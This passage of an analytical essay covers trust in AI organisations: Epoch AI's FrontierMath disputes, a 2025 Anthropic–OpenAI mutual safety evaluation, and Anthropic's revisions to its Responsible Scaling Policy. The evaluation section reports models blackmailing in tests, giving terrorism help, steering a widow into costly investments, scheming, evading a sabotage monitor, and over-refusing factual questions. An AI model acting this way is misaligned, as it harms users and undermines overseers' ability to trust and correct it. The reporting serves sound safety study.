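Outsiders cannot check everything Epoch promised, because only the mathematicians know what Epoch told them before they started on later projects. Epoch's funding page gives exact amounts for most of its large donations but no amounts for its work with companies, so readers cannot work out how much of its income comes from OpenAI. The page does disclose that Epoch invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor shares, a potential conflict of interest that many readers would not have guessed.

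### Errors in the problems

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch posted the warning in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* before human reviewers had finished checking, and promised corrected scores.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released on 12 June, put the final share of problems with errors at 42%, which was worse than the earlier count. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, leaving 338. It kept the old version available. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a company blog, reported that all scores rose but that the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

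These errors are a failure of ability, in Mayer and colleagues' sense, whereas the hidden funding raised doubts about integrity. They matter a great deal in a benchmark because a wrong solution makes the computer reject a correct answer. Epoch had earlier estimated that the models then available could solve fewer than 70% of the problems, but some of the rest may have been unsolvable only because they were faulty. Expert mathematicians had vetted the questions, so the number of errors is a reason to be cautious about Epoch's other private tests.

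Keeping most of the problems secret probably made the errors harder to find. Epoch had published only 12 as samples. Thousands of mathematicians could have examined a public benchmark, but publication would also have put the answers into the training data of future models. Anyone who runs a secret test has to pay for checking that outsiders could otherwise do for free.

Epoch handled the errors much better than it had handled the funding. It warned readers during the review, gave the number of corrections, and did not wait for a contractor to expose the fault. However, it did the audit with OpenAI, whose access had caused the earlier dispute. Epoch's funding page lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its work with OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's involvement does not make the corrections suspect, but an independent group of mathematicians could check a sample in confidence and publish the error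 rate.

### The departure of the Mechanize founders

In April 2025, three months after his apology, Besiroglu left Epoch with two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, to found a company called Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that AI developers could use to train models to do people's jobs. Their stated aim was to automate the whole economy as soon as possible.

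The announcement drew complaints about this aim and about the damage to Epoch's reputation. One of Epoch's directors joked online about getting "a comms crisis" for a birthday, according to *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025). Epoch shared the announcement and wished the founders well, which some critics took as an endorsement.

*Jeroen W's Shortform* expressed a fear of "another situation like Anthropic", in which people connected to effective altruism start a company that makes AI more powerful instead of safer. Others objected that money meant for AI safety had supported the earlier work of Mechanize's founders. Habryka asked whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks.

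The founders argued that automating all labour could create vast abundance. Their defenders on the EA Forum added that the founders had never hidden their doubts about the usual arguments for AI risk. Barnett and Erdil had debated the subject on Epoch's podcast, and one commenter thought anyone who had listened would not have been surprised. On this view, the critics had assumed that an institute studying AI trends with a safety funder's money must share the funder's worries.

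Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed, and said that his views were his own and that his staff disagreed among themselves. He had helped start Epoch partly to learn more about the risks of AI, and had become more sceptical of them in the process. He thought there was a 15% chance that AI would be bad for humanity overall, but favoured faster development, partly because he wanted his older relatives to benefit from AI. Some readers found this selfish. Sevilla replied that it was normal to care more about the people one loves, and that he had turned down opportunities at the major labs because he thought Epoch's work did more good.

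In early 2023 Epoch was raising money to cover its work until September 2025. One commenter suggested that if Epoch's outlook had changed in the meantime, it may have been spending money from donors who would no longer have given it. The commenter wondered whether an organisation in that position should offer to return some of it, but acknowledged that the donors had arguably received the research they paid for. Sevilla made a similar point, noting that two well-known forecasts of dangerous AI progress relied heavily on Epoch's data, although he disagreed with both forecasts.

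The complaint about Mechanize is weaker than the complaint about FrontierMath. In the FrontierMath case, Epoch had withheld facts from contributors that could have changed their decision to take part. Nobody in the EA Forum discussion identified a promise that the Mechanize founders had broken by leaving, and an institute cannot control what its former staff do. The critics' strongest point was that Epoch had raised money and recruited staff on the EA Forum, where readers could easily assume that it shared their aim of making AI safe.

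On its funding page, Epoch now calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and acknowledges that some of its projects may speed up AI development. A donor who wants to slow AI down can therefore decline to give. Coefficient Giving knew about both disputes and has continued to support Epoch. In October 2026 it gave the institute $22.7 million, its largest grant to Epoch so far.

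## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost confidence in where it was going. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, resigned in December 2020. The next year he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues started Anthropic. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit, but in 2019 it set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Amodei has since denied that the group left over the Microsoft deal, or over selling AI products as such. He says they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to do these things carefully and honestly, and that it made more sense to pursue their own plan than to keep arguing over someone else's.

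OpenAI was publicly friendly about the departures and said it expected the new venture to do more research and less product development. But Anthropic began selling its Claude models in 2023, and the two companies have competed for customers and staff ever since. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, Anthropic's founders doubted OpenAI's integrity, at least in the sense that they did not accept its leaders' principles.

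### How the exercise worked

In early summer 2025 the two companies nevertheless agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2025) reported its tests of Anthropic's models and described the project as the first major exercise of its kind between labs.

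Anthropic tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two that reasoned at length before answering, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on sale, and newer models have since replaced them. The testers used each company's API, the paid interface for software developers, so they did not examine finished products such as ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. Each company also relaxed some of its API's safety filters for the other. Otherwise, the filters might have blocked dangerous requests before they reached the model, and the testers would have learned about the filters instead.

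Anthropic mostly tested what models would try to do in difficult, invented situations. It used a version of Claude Opus 4 as an automated auditor, which made up settings and played the user. Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Anthropic looked for models that helped users do harm, flattered them, leaked information about apparent wrongdoing, or acted to preserve themselves. It also measured whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it.

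OpenAI tested whether a model obeyed its operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, and whether it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. It also measured how often the model made up facts, and tested whether it would scheme, for example by lying about a task it had not completed.

The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, helped to arrange the exercise, and Apollo had worked with OpenAI on the scheming tests.

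### What each company found

Some of the worst results for OpenAI concerned misuse. When the operator's instructions encouraged compliance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to build bombs or plan terrorist attacks, usually after a simple, direct request. In a less dramatic example, GPT-4.1 played a financial adviser whose firm wanted higher fees. It recommended that a cautious 68-year-old widow put 55% of her money into shares and other risky holdings, including cryptocurrency and funds that used borrowing to triple their gains and losses. Her annual fees would have risen from about 1% to about 3%.

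Anthropic also ran its own fictional scenarios, designed to tempt models into serious harm. The model o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had modified the scenarios for these two models, so their figures cannot be compared with those for the others. Bowman and colleagues regarded such results as proof that a model *could* behave this way, and said they had found reason for concern about every model they tested, including Anthropic's own.

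The most unfavourable result for Anthropic was that Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI had switched off web browsing to make these tests harder. On questions about music, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the time, and only 25% of the answers it did give were right. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini usually attempted an answer, but made up facts more often. On a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. On short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so they seem to have differed there mainly in their willingness to guess.

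The scheming tests found almost no difference between the companies. OpenAI put each model through 13 scenarios 100 times and calculated how often it schemed. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. A model that always schemed in one scenario and never in the other 12 would have the same average, about 8%, as one that schemed in 8% of runs in every scenario. Because the average can't distinguish a single severe weakness from a mild general one, OpenAI also counted the scenarios that produced no scheming.

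Both companies published results that favoured their rival. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude was the best of the tested models at following an operator's instructions when a user contradicted them. OpenAI's automatic marking made Claude look slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini on one set of jailbreaks, but its staff read many of the transcripts and concluded that most of the gap came from marking errors. This suggests that OpenAI was not simply trying to embarrass a competitor, since it could have published the raw scores without checking them.

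### Tests designed for another company's models

Neither company built new tests, which limits what the results can support. OpenAI had found many of its trick prompts by attacking its own models, then replayed them to Claude. A prompt that exploits a weakness in a GPT model may do nothing to Claude, which could have other weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI had looked for. Anthropic's researchers had designed their blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, so these tests may likewise have been too easy on OpenAI's models.

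In some of Anthropic's tests, the software that connected the models to their tools suited Claude but was unfamiliar to OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues blamed these mistakes almost entirely on their own set-up. In a separate test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Most of the difference probably reflected how well each model could work without its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, which Anthropic's software did not preserve, rather than how dangerous it was.

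The companies also had unequal access to each other's models. OpenAI published passages of Claude's written reasoning and noted that Opus 4 seemed to avoid words associated with lying even when it was deceiving someone. Anthropic could not run its tests that needed access to a model's private reasoning on OpenAI's models.

Both companies warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking. The exercise was better suited to finding blind spots. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's tests, including those on whistleblowing, covered areas that its own tests did not prioritise.

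### What a rival can check

Neither company made itself very vulnerable to the other in this exercise, because anyone could already buy access to the six models and look for faults in them. Anthropic, for example, published work by members of its fellowship programme and researchers at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, who used more than 300,000 scenarios to compare models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Unlike that comparison, the 2025 exercise was mutual, and each company knew that the other was preparing a report too. The agreement also provided for relaxed filters and a chance to correct misunderstandings.

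A competitor is well qualified to test another company's models. It employs people who know how models fail, has expensive testing tools, and gains if customers learn that the other company's product is unsafe. Its praise is therefore more convincing than a company's praise of itself.

Two companies reporting on each other may go easy on each other, since harsh criticism could provoke the same in return. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication, which gave each a right of reply, as Omega had given Redwood and Conjecture, but also a chance to bargain. They did not publish earlier drafts, so outsiders cannot tell whether either softened anything. The examples of GPT-4.1 helping with terrorism make a complete whitewash implausible, but a tacit agreement to avoid certain subjects would be much harder to detect.

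The larger limitation was what the companies had agreed to test. Customers had already been using the models for some time, which gave Anthropic's researchers some reassurance but meant that the exercise could not have stopped a dangerous release. The exercise did not cover how either company trained its models or what either was secretly developing, and it could not show whether managers listened to worried staff or gave safety teams enough time. No test of o3 would have revealed OpenAI's exit agreements or the agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later during an internal evaluation.

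The exercise gave useful evidence about ability, meaning how well each company had made its models safe. It also gave a little evidence about integrity, since both companies published findings that reflected badly on themselves. It hardly addressed the original reason for the split, which concerned the judgement and honesty of OpenAI's leaders.

### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, after the testing but before the reports came out, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. An Anthropic spokesman told *WIRED* that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that those terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train competing models.

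OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard industry practice. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI said it respected the decision but found it disappointing. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

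The two explanations can both be true. Suppose an OpenAI engineer gives Claude and an unfinished GPT-5 the same 500 programming tasks and finds that Claude does better on 60 of them. The engineer has benchmarked a competitor, which OpenAI considers normal. But if colleagues use those 60 tasks to decide what to fix before launch, OpenAI has used Claude to help build a competing product, which Anthropic's terms prohibit. Only the two companies could see what OpenAI had done with the results, and neither published its records.

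Commercial rivalry was part of the background. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* noted that the block came as GPT-5 neared release. Earlier that year, Anthropic had also restricted access for Windsurf, a coding software company, after rumours that OpenAI might buy it. These events do not show that the alleged breach was a pretext, since a company may have a legitimate complaint and also be glad to inconvenience a competitor.

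Despite the dispute, both companies published their safety reports less than four weeks later. They could apparently cooperate on a narrow safety project while distrusting each other about products. But Anthropic's exception for safety testing let Anthropic decide what counted as safety testing. A company that may have to publish unfavourable findings about its supplier's model would be in a stronger position if a contract guaranteed its access.

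### Attempts to repeat it

In Anthropic's report, Bowman and colleagues welcomed the precedent but expected close coordination with other developers to remain a small part of their safety testing, because it required a lot of organising and expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought that releasing tests for anyone to use would be easier to expand. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but wanted more standardised software for future rounds. It suggested that independent bodies, such as the American and British government institutes, would be especially useful for this.

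In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to a more formal agreement even before that summer's security incidents. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms: the agreement would have been legally binding, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

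Later accounts disagree about what happened to the cross-testing deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. Both articles followed up an earlier story. Neither company seems to have announced a signed agreement or published a second round of results.

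The agreement would have improved only modestly on the pilot, even if the companies had signed it. A binding contract could have made access more secure than it was in August 2025, and the promise about data might have eased fears that a competitor would learn too much. But because the agreement excluded unreleased models, the tests would still have come too late to affect a launch.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the work had been going on for several weeks, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). This brought a third company into the cooperation, though not necessarily into the mutual testing. That autumn, both OpenAI and Anthropic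 turned to outside evaluators for reviews involving access to internal material, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* and ITPro reported.

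## Anthropic's changed safety commitments

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, many people who worried about AI safety funded the new company, joined it or gave it the benefit of the doubt, partly because of what they thought it had promised. Some had heard that it would not advance the capability frontier, the level set by the most capable models anyone has released. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out the safeguards it would put in place as its models became more dangerous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the US Senate for mandatory testing of companies like his own.

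Anthropic has since moved away from all these positions, but it did not necessarily break its word each time. A company breaks a commitment if it acts against a rule that is still in force, and revises one if it first changes the rule by an accepted procedure. It may also never have made the commitment, but let people keep believing it had.

### What supporters heard about the frontier

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, believed that it had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. According to the AI safety writer Mikhail Samin, the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, another early investor, believed this too. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, talked with Amodei at some length in October 2022 and came away with the similar impression that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but would release only second-best ones and wait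 for a competitor to raise the standard. It could then study the most powerful systems without pushing its rivals to move faster. Ruben Bloom, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that he should worry less because the company was committed to not pushing the frontier.

Anthropic was vaguer in public. In March 2023 it said it had trained the first version of Claude a year earlier, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and begun deploying it once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. This explanation set no rule for later releases. Claude 2, released that summer, was still substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, so Anthropic's conduct was consistent with what its supporters believed.

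In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Its later models have regularly advanced the frontier. When a LessWrong user asked several Anthropic employees at a party about Moskovitz's belief, some replied that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been a strategic priority a couple of years before.

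The same user listed the possible explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into Amodei's words, or Amodei might have expressed himself badly, changed his mind, chosen words that reassured without committing him, or lied. The user thought that even careless wording would be serious from someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

Several people took away much the same message, apparently from separate conversations, so it is less likely to have been one listener's wishful thinking. But nobody has published what Amodei said. Even Habryka, one of Anthropic's more persistent critics, accepts that the evidence is mostly private and looks ambiguous from outside. The public evidence is too thin to establish a broken promise. It does support the lesser criticism that Anthropic could have told its investors and recruits before Claude 3 Opus that it no longer meant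 to hold back, and there is no sign that it did. Someone who had taken a job believing Anthropic would hold back lost as much as if the promise had been explicit.

### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

The RSP was a written document, so its history is much easier to check. Holden Karnofsky and METR developed the general idea in 2023, before Karnofsky joined Anthropic. The idea relied on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before going further.

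Anthropic grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 the next level of risk. Anthropic left the higher levels to be defined later, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it", but promised in version 1.0 to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Its central pledge was to pause training or delay releasing new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called this pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP".

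The pledge had exceptions from early on. METR's introduction to the idea suggested that a cautious developer that had exhausted every alternative might continue if others were racing ahead dangerously, provided that it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic included a narrower exception in the second version of its policy. If a competitor reached a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its requirements, because it would then add little to the overall risk. Anthropic could also revise the policy as a whole.

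In conversation, however, its employees seem to have presented the RSP as binding. Habryka says they told him more than a dozen times that it tied them to the mast, like Ulysses, who had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He had asked about the frontier, and by his account they answered that, whatever people thought they had heard about it, the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should hold Anthropic to it. When a critic complained on LessWrong that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes".

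Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Drake Thomas, another employee, also thinks critics have taken that comment out of context. But he accepts the broader complaint, writing that much of the policy's first version, and many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place.

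### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each danger threshold, and extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic kept the main pledge, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), issued that March, still called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

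The rewrite dropped two smaller promises. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to write its ASL-4 tests before training a model that needed ASL-3 protections. Samin compared the versions and found that neither the changelog nor the announcement mentioned either removal. Anthropic did not acknowledge dropping the ASL-4 promise until its March 2025 changelog, more than five months late.

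That promise became important in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) pointed out that Anthropic had originally promised to define ASL-4 but had not done so. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated". The company's main version history did not mention the change, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

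Hubinger rejected the claim that ASL-4 was still undefined, replying that the current policy specified the relevant thresholds and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against them before release. Lovely answered a similar objection from the company by noting that the 2023 promise also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing. Both seem to be right about the facts. Anthropic has a further technical defence, because it said that it was applying ASL-3 as a precaution and had not determined that the model required it. In any case, it had withdrawn the original promise by then, so this was a revision with very poor notice rather than a breach.

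Another change came about a week before the release. ASL-3 had required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by its own staff. The new version no longer covered theft by employees who had any access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, thought this might be a significant reduction in security. Karnofsky later explained that people at Anthropic had understood the standard differently, and that stopping sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may be a good technical reason, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it, and a company about to miss its own target has an incentive to judge the target unreasonable.

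### Positions on legislation

In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate hearing that the law should require tests and audits at regular points during training, and require models to meet set standards before release. The next year California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to write safety plans and follow them. Anthropic objected to letting the state sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred, and wanted the bill to focus on companies that had caused catastrophes. It also opposed creating a new agency with the power to set safety requirements. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and pointed out that its own RSP was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous in many places when staff first applied it to a product.

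Legislators fully accepted five of the nine amendments Anthropic requested to SB 1047 and partly accepted three more, by Samin's count. Anthropic then wrote a letter that acknowledged the bill's benefits but did not formally support it. Samin alleges that this let the company tell Amazon, a major investor, that it had not backed the bill, while its own staff believed it had. Anthropic explained publicly that it wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety and make it more adaptable. The bill did not become law. In 2025 Amodei wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency", which seems to leave out the audits he had recommended to the Senate.

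Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised New York's RAISE Act that year, warning that large fines for minor violations would be "a real risk to smaller companies". However, the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Samin calls Clark's remark a lie. It was misleading, but we can only infer whether Clark knew that.

None of this broke a promise, because Amodei had given the Senate his opinion about good policy and Anthropic had not promised to support any particular bill. Companies may also learn from trying to apply their own rules. But if the RSP was too immature for a state to enforce, Anthropic's staff should have been more careful about describing it to critics as binding. Anthropic has since cited the RAISE Act, a later Californian law and European rules as evidence that its policy helped shape regulation.

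### Samin's post and the objection to it

Samin collected these complaints and revisited the secret exit agreements in "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy", which he posted on LessWrong in late November 2025. He urged Anthropic's employees to demand stronger governance or consider stopping work on making its models more capable, though he thought the other frontier labs were worse.

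His best evidence concerns the RSP, because anyone can compare its versions and see which promises Anthropic removed. Readers cannot check his claims that rest on unnamed sources, such as a report that Anthropic's representatives privately told European officials they opposed making RSPs compulsory.

Samin also argued more generally that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their changes of mind should go in various directions, like a random walk, but that each had instead made Anthropic look more like a less responsible company. This test is useful, but it doesn't account for where Anthropic started. A company whose first policy is too strict will mostly loosen it, even if it learns honestly. Some revisions also added requirements, including the threshold for models that speed up AI research. Still, when a company repeatedly concludes that its most demanding promises were mistakes,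 outsiders have reason to expect it to do so again.

The main objection came from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. He thought the post was designed to lower trust in Anthropic instead of helping readers understand it. He argued that calling a company "untrustworthy" means little without saying whether the comparison is with other labs, companies in general or some stated standard. He also found it hard to tell Samin's evidence from his guesses. For example, Samin claimed that Anthropic was about as focused on selling products as OpenAI, but gave no figures for how either company divided its staff or computing power. Ngo wanted a shorter list of solid claims, each showing that Anthropic had violated a clear and desirable standard. He thought criticism without such claims mostly created "a miasma of distrust".

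Samin replied that a system can have many parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole, and that a true conclusion does not always need qualifying. He had written the post to get people who could explain away each incident separately to consider what to conclude from the incidents together. He offered to correct any specific error and complained that Ngo was discussing him instead of the facts. Another commenter agreed that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then gone against them, whatever Samin's motives were.

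Ngo's objection is good against Samin's headline and claims about motives. It is much weaker against Samin's comparison of the RSP's versions, where Anthropic had set the standard itself and then removed promises without listing the removals. The post would probably have been harder to dismiss if Samin had published only that comparison. Ngo sympathised with the frustration behind the post and conceded that the community had historically been too ready to trust the labs.

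Samin asked Anthropic's staff whether their leaders would keep a promise if it meant falling behind in the race. Anthropic partly answered this question three months later.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version and dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic weighs the risks of its models against their benefits and publishes its reasoning. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

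Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. It will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and it cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It defines "highly capable" as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation applies, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. In a close race, neither is likely to last long, because a rival will usually be near the frontier and at least one may have weak safeguards.

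In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a roadmap of safety goals against which it will grade itself. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to keep it accountable, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

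Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an article published the same day. It said the old policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But Anthropic had also expected to have clear evidence when a model crossed a danger threshold, which it could use to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also been slow to act on safety, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the protections Anthropic expected to need later, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

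Anthropic said it could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that he did not consider the change a U-turn, and that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Chris Painter of METR welcomed the public risk reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could build gradually with no single moment that caused alarm.

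### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who had led the revision, defended it at length on the forums the same day. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause. But he did not regret the change and thought it should have come sooner.

Karnofsky argued that rigid promises can force a company to do the wrong thing. In 2023 nobody knew which protections would matter most in 2026. Anthropic had put great effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief could not quickly copy a model's weights. He thought this was a reasonable bet, but worried that it had drawn attention away from many duller security improvements. He thought ambitious but achievable targets worked better, just as a runner goes faster by aiming for a personal best than for the world record.

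He also said that the pledge put pressure on Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Staff knew that the company might have to stop work for years if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so they had a strong motive to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky did not think they had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. His argument is serious and uncomfortable for Anthropic, because it implies that outsiders should have been wary of the company's earlier safety findings.

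Finally, he doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would make the world safer. Some competitors would use it to catch up. Without convincing evidence of danger, governments would probably think Anthropic was raising a false alarm and take its later warnings less seriously. He could imagine circumstances where a lone pause would be right, and had written some down privately, but he did not think anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise. He added that achieving a voluntary pause had never been a core aim of RSPs.

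Karnofsky's account is unusually candid and detailed, though he has a stake as an Anthropic employee and the husband of one of its co-founders. Habryka and Thomas both say he never described the RSP to them as ironclad. Other Anthropic employees did describe it that way, and Karnofsky's consistency does not help the people who believed them.

### The people who had relied on the pledge

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied in April 2026. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to use it, and did not insist that it keep a bad policy just because it had promised to. But he objected that others had acted on the promise, so Anthropic owed them more than a good argument for changing course. He also said Anthropic would find it harder to win trust or coordinate with other labs and governments.

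Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who put a similar complaint to Thomas, identified several groups who might have been affected. He said Anthropic's staff had used the RSP to answer critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, though he thought the talk about the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the point about regulation, because Anthropic had hoped legislators would eventually turn such commitments into law.

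The loss is easiest to see for an individual. Suppose an engineer turned down a government safety institute in 2024 and joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Two years later, the company explains, perhaps correctly, that the promise was a mistake. Resigning would not undo the two years the engineer spent working on more capable models.

Mowshowitz also denied that the new policy merely continued the old one. The earlier exception applied when a competitor had reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, and Anthropic would add little risk by following. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may be the first to reach such a threshold. Anthropic's text supports him, since the company wrote that a race against developers with weak protections had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the pledge before the exception's conditions had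 been met.

Mowshowitz and Karnofsky disagreed most sharply about the anger the change provoked. Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that it is wrong to loosen a promise. Mowshowitz answered that this presumption was the only thing that had made the promise binding. Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion in lost sales, and breaking its pledge to pause would cost $1 billion in departing staff and lost goodwill. If the company considers only money, it will break the pledge. If its supporters forgive every well-argued revision, the cost of breaking the pledge falls close to zero, and the company would break it to avoid even a cheap pause. Karnofsky is right that anger can also discourage companies from correcting real mistakes, so supporters have to be able to welcome a better policy while still trusting the company's next promise less.

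Habryka took roughly this position. He thought the old RSP had been unworkable, and that Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it. But he thought anyone who breaks promises should be held accountable. He also objected when Thomas described Anthropic as "committed" to its new reporting rules, and suggested "intending" instead.

### When a change of mind damages trust

By the definitions above, version 3.0 was a revision. Anthropic's rules allowed it, the board approved it, and nobody has shown that, before the change, the company trained or released a model that the old pledge should have stopped. But in Mayer and colleagues' terms, people can lose faith in a company's integrity if it drops a principle they had counted on. How much faith they should lose depends on how the company made the change.

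Anthropic gave some notice by announcing the change before any pause was due, which was much better than the silent deletions of 2024. But the new policy took effect on the day it was published. According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of something like it by January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it that February. In March, the company issued the version of the RSP that still called it a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. This statement was not false, because Anthropic had not yet decided to change course. But a sentence saying that the pledge was under review would have warned anyone about to accept a job or invest because of it.

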